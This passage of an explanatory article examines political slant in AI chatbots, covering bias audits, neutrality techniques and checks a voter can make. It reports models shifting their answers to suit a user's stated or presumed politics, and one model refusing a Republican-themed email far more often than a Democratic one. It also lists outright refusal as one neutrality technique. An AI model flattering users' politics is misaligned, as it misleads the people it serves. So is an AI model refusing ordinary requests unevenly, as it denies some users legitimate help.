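The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Angry questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and angry liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to this test but gives no scores for newer models.

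OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias. That figure looks better than it is because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT is similar, OpenAI's estimate amounts to at most one biased response in every 575 political ones. Outside researchers have found slant far more often, so they and OpenAI must be counting different things.

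In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall objects to companies using their own models as graders, because a slanted model may not detect its own slant and the public won't trust a company that grades itself. (Anthropic said in April that it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review.) Hall adds that models' grades often differ from people's impressions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 100 answers chosen to be hard to judge, and found a correlation of 0.63 between the average ratings of three models and those of three people.

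Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, so Republican sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. People saw a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. In a later round in the summer of 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning.

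Each method misses something. Paired prompts reveal whether a model gives one side more help on request, but not necessarily which side its answers favor when the voter asks a neutral question. OpenAI's test includes neutral questions, but a grader that sees only one answer can't tell whether the model would have treated the other side differently. Readers can notice loaded wording that a model grader accepts. But a reader who has never heard the argument that a cap leaves large apartments half empty won't notice when it is missing, and she may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant.

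The result also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The rise may have been smaller than the fall partly because there was less room to move.

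In a follow-up, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time as the one an unidentified asker wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit a presumed researcher. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged these shifts, so they could be smaller in ordinary conversation. Still, a model that gives left-leaning answers in a test may give right-leaning ones to a conservative user.

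### Neutrality, disclosure or several models

Researchers disagree about what to do with a slant once they have found it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be fully neutral, because a position halfway between left and right is still political, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. But they think a model can come closer to neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so.

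| Technique | What it could mean for the rent cap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant won't discuss the cap | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a cap is, but not whether to adopt one | It doesn't answer her question |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant is still there |
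| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and both sides alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics | It reinforces what she already believes |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's leanings | The model may still influence people who know them |
| Neutrality through diversity | She can choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse her |

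Reflective neutrality would be useless to a voter who wants disagreement, because it is sycophantic by design. Maximum equal approval, another approximation of neutrality, aims for the highest approval that both sides can share equally.

The best argument for making the default answer as neutral as possible is that it protects the majority of users, who won't read a label or consult a second assistant. Some evidence also suggests that developers can do it. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

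However, an answer can seem neutral and still be slanted. Harrison notes that the neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", which a model could easily add to a summary that still cites research for only one side. When Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, Claude's framing became more consistent, but its answers became less helpful by about as much.

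Extra training worked better. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, using a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer that another model had written on each topic. A judge placed each of Qwen3-14B's answers on a scale between the two. Answers in the middle earned the highest reward, and evasive ones earned little or nothing. After about 1,000 training prompts, Qwen3-14B beat every leading model they tested on both framing and helpfulness.

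AI judges produced all those scores, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the middle depends on the two slanted answers. If the right-leaning answer is more extreme than the left-leaning one, the supposed midpoint will lean right. The midpoint may also be false. Hall further objects that neutral answers may favour the status quo.

Developers can disclose a model's slant instead of searching for a political midpoint. Readers who know a newspaper's politics can allow for them, and a model whose slant is disclosed at least isn't presented as impartial. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" showing where a model leans on economic and social questions and what might have caused it. But one label could hardly describe a model that is liberal on healthcare and conservative on policing, or one that changes its answers when the user mentions her party.

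Evidence that labels help is mixed. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models still influenced people who knew about the bias. In the bias-warning experiment, only a specific warning made ChatGPT noticeably less persuasive. People also grew warier of the same model whether researchers told them it leaned left or right. A label can therefore make users more cautious without helping them judge which arguments deserve caution.

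Hall sees some appeal in having several models with different politics, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. Voters could compare the models' answers, as people compare newspapers. The benchmark of default answers gives this idea some support, since eight models together covered far more of the opinion groups than any one of them did.

The main objection is that the available models are too similar. In Hall's summer 2025 ratings, every major model except Gemini leaned noticeably left, so agreement among three assistants may just reflect a shared slant. Even if models became more diverse, people might choose the one that agrees with them. Hall worries about this too. Democrats, Republicans and independents in his study all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, but rating an answer in a survey is easier than choosing an assistant that regularly contradicts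 you.

### Checks a user can make

The voter can use several of the researchers' methods herself without waiting for developers to settle this, although the researchers tested them on models, not on users trying to avoid being misled. The exception is asking for a neutral answer, since human readers rated the resulting answers as less slanted. This is easy to do, but it doesn't prove that the answer is balanced.

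A more informative check is to ask for each side's case in a separate conversation, so that the first case doesn't influence the second. This is an informal version of the paired-prompt test, with the same wording and requested length for both sides. The user can then compare the quality of the evidence, the number of hedges and whether either case ends by conceding to the other.

Trying each request only once may mislead her, because answers vary. The Stochastic Parrot found that GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email about a Republican neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, but refused the Democratic version in only 1 of 10. If those rates are typical, trying each request once would reveal the difference 63 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9). The rest of the time, she would usually see no difference.

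She can also reverse the question by asking whether her city should introduce a cap, then asking in a new conversation whether a city that already has one should repeal it. Researchers used this kind of reversal to show that chatbots favour existing policies. If the assistant opposes both the cap and its repeal, its advice may reflect a preference for the status quo more than the cap's effect on rents. Opposing both can still be right, though, because repeal would disrupt the lives of tenants who had relied on the cap.

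She can also ask once as a supporter and once as an opponent. Törnberg and Schimmel's work suggests that the answers may differ considerably, and points that appear in both are less likely to be flattery. She also shouldn't demand a very short answer. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removing a 30-word limit was enough to reduce the share of one-sided answers.

Other checks are reasonable but untested. The voter could paste the summary into a new conversation and ask what a landlord would reject in it, then ask the same about a tenant. The assistant will probably find something for both because she asked it to, so the number of complaints means little. It would be more useful to compare how serious they are, since a missing argument is worse than an unflattering verb. A model from another company may also catch problems the first one missed, as Claude caught uneven pairs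 that GPT-5 had passed.

Finally, she could read something an advocate wrote, such as a leaflet from a landlords' association, and mark each argument that the assistant left out. She should do the same with one from a tenants' union. Both will be selective, but she can still use them to find omissions, including any that all the assistants share. If the landlords' leaflet has a page on banks that refuse to lend to builders, and the assistant never mentioned lending, she can ask about that next.
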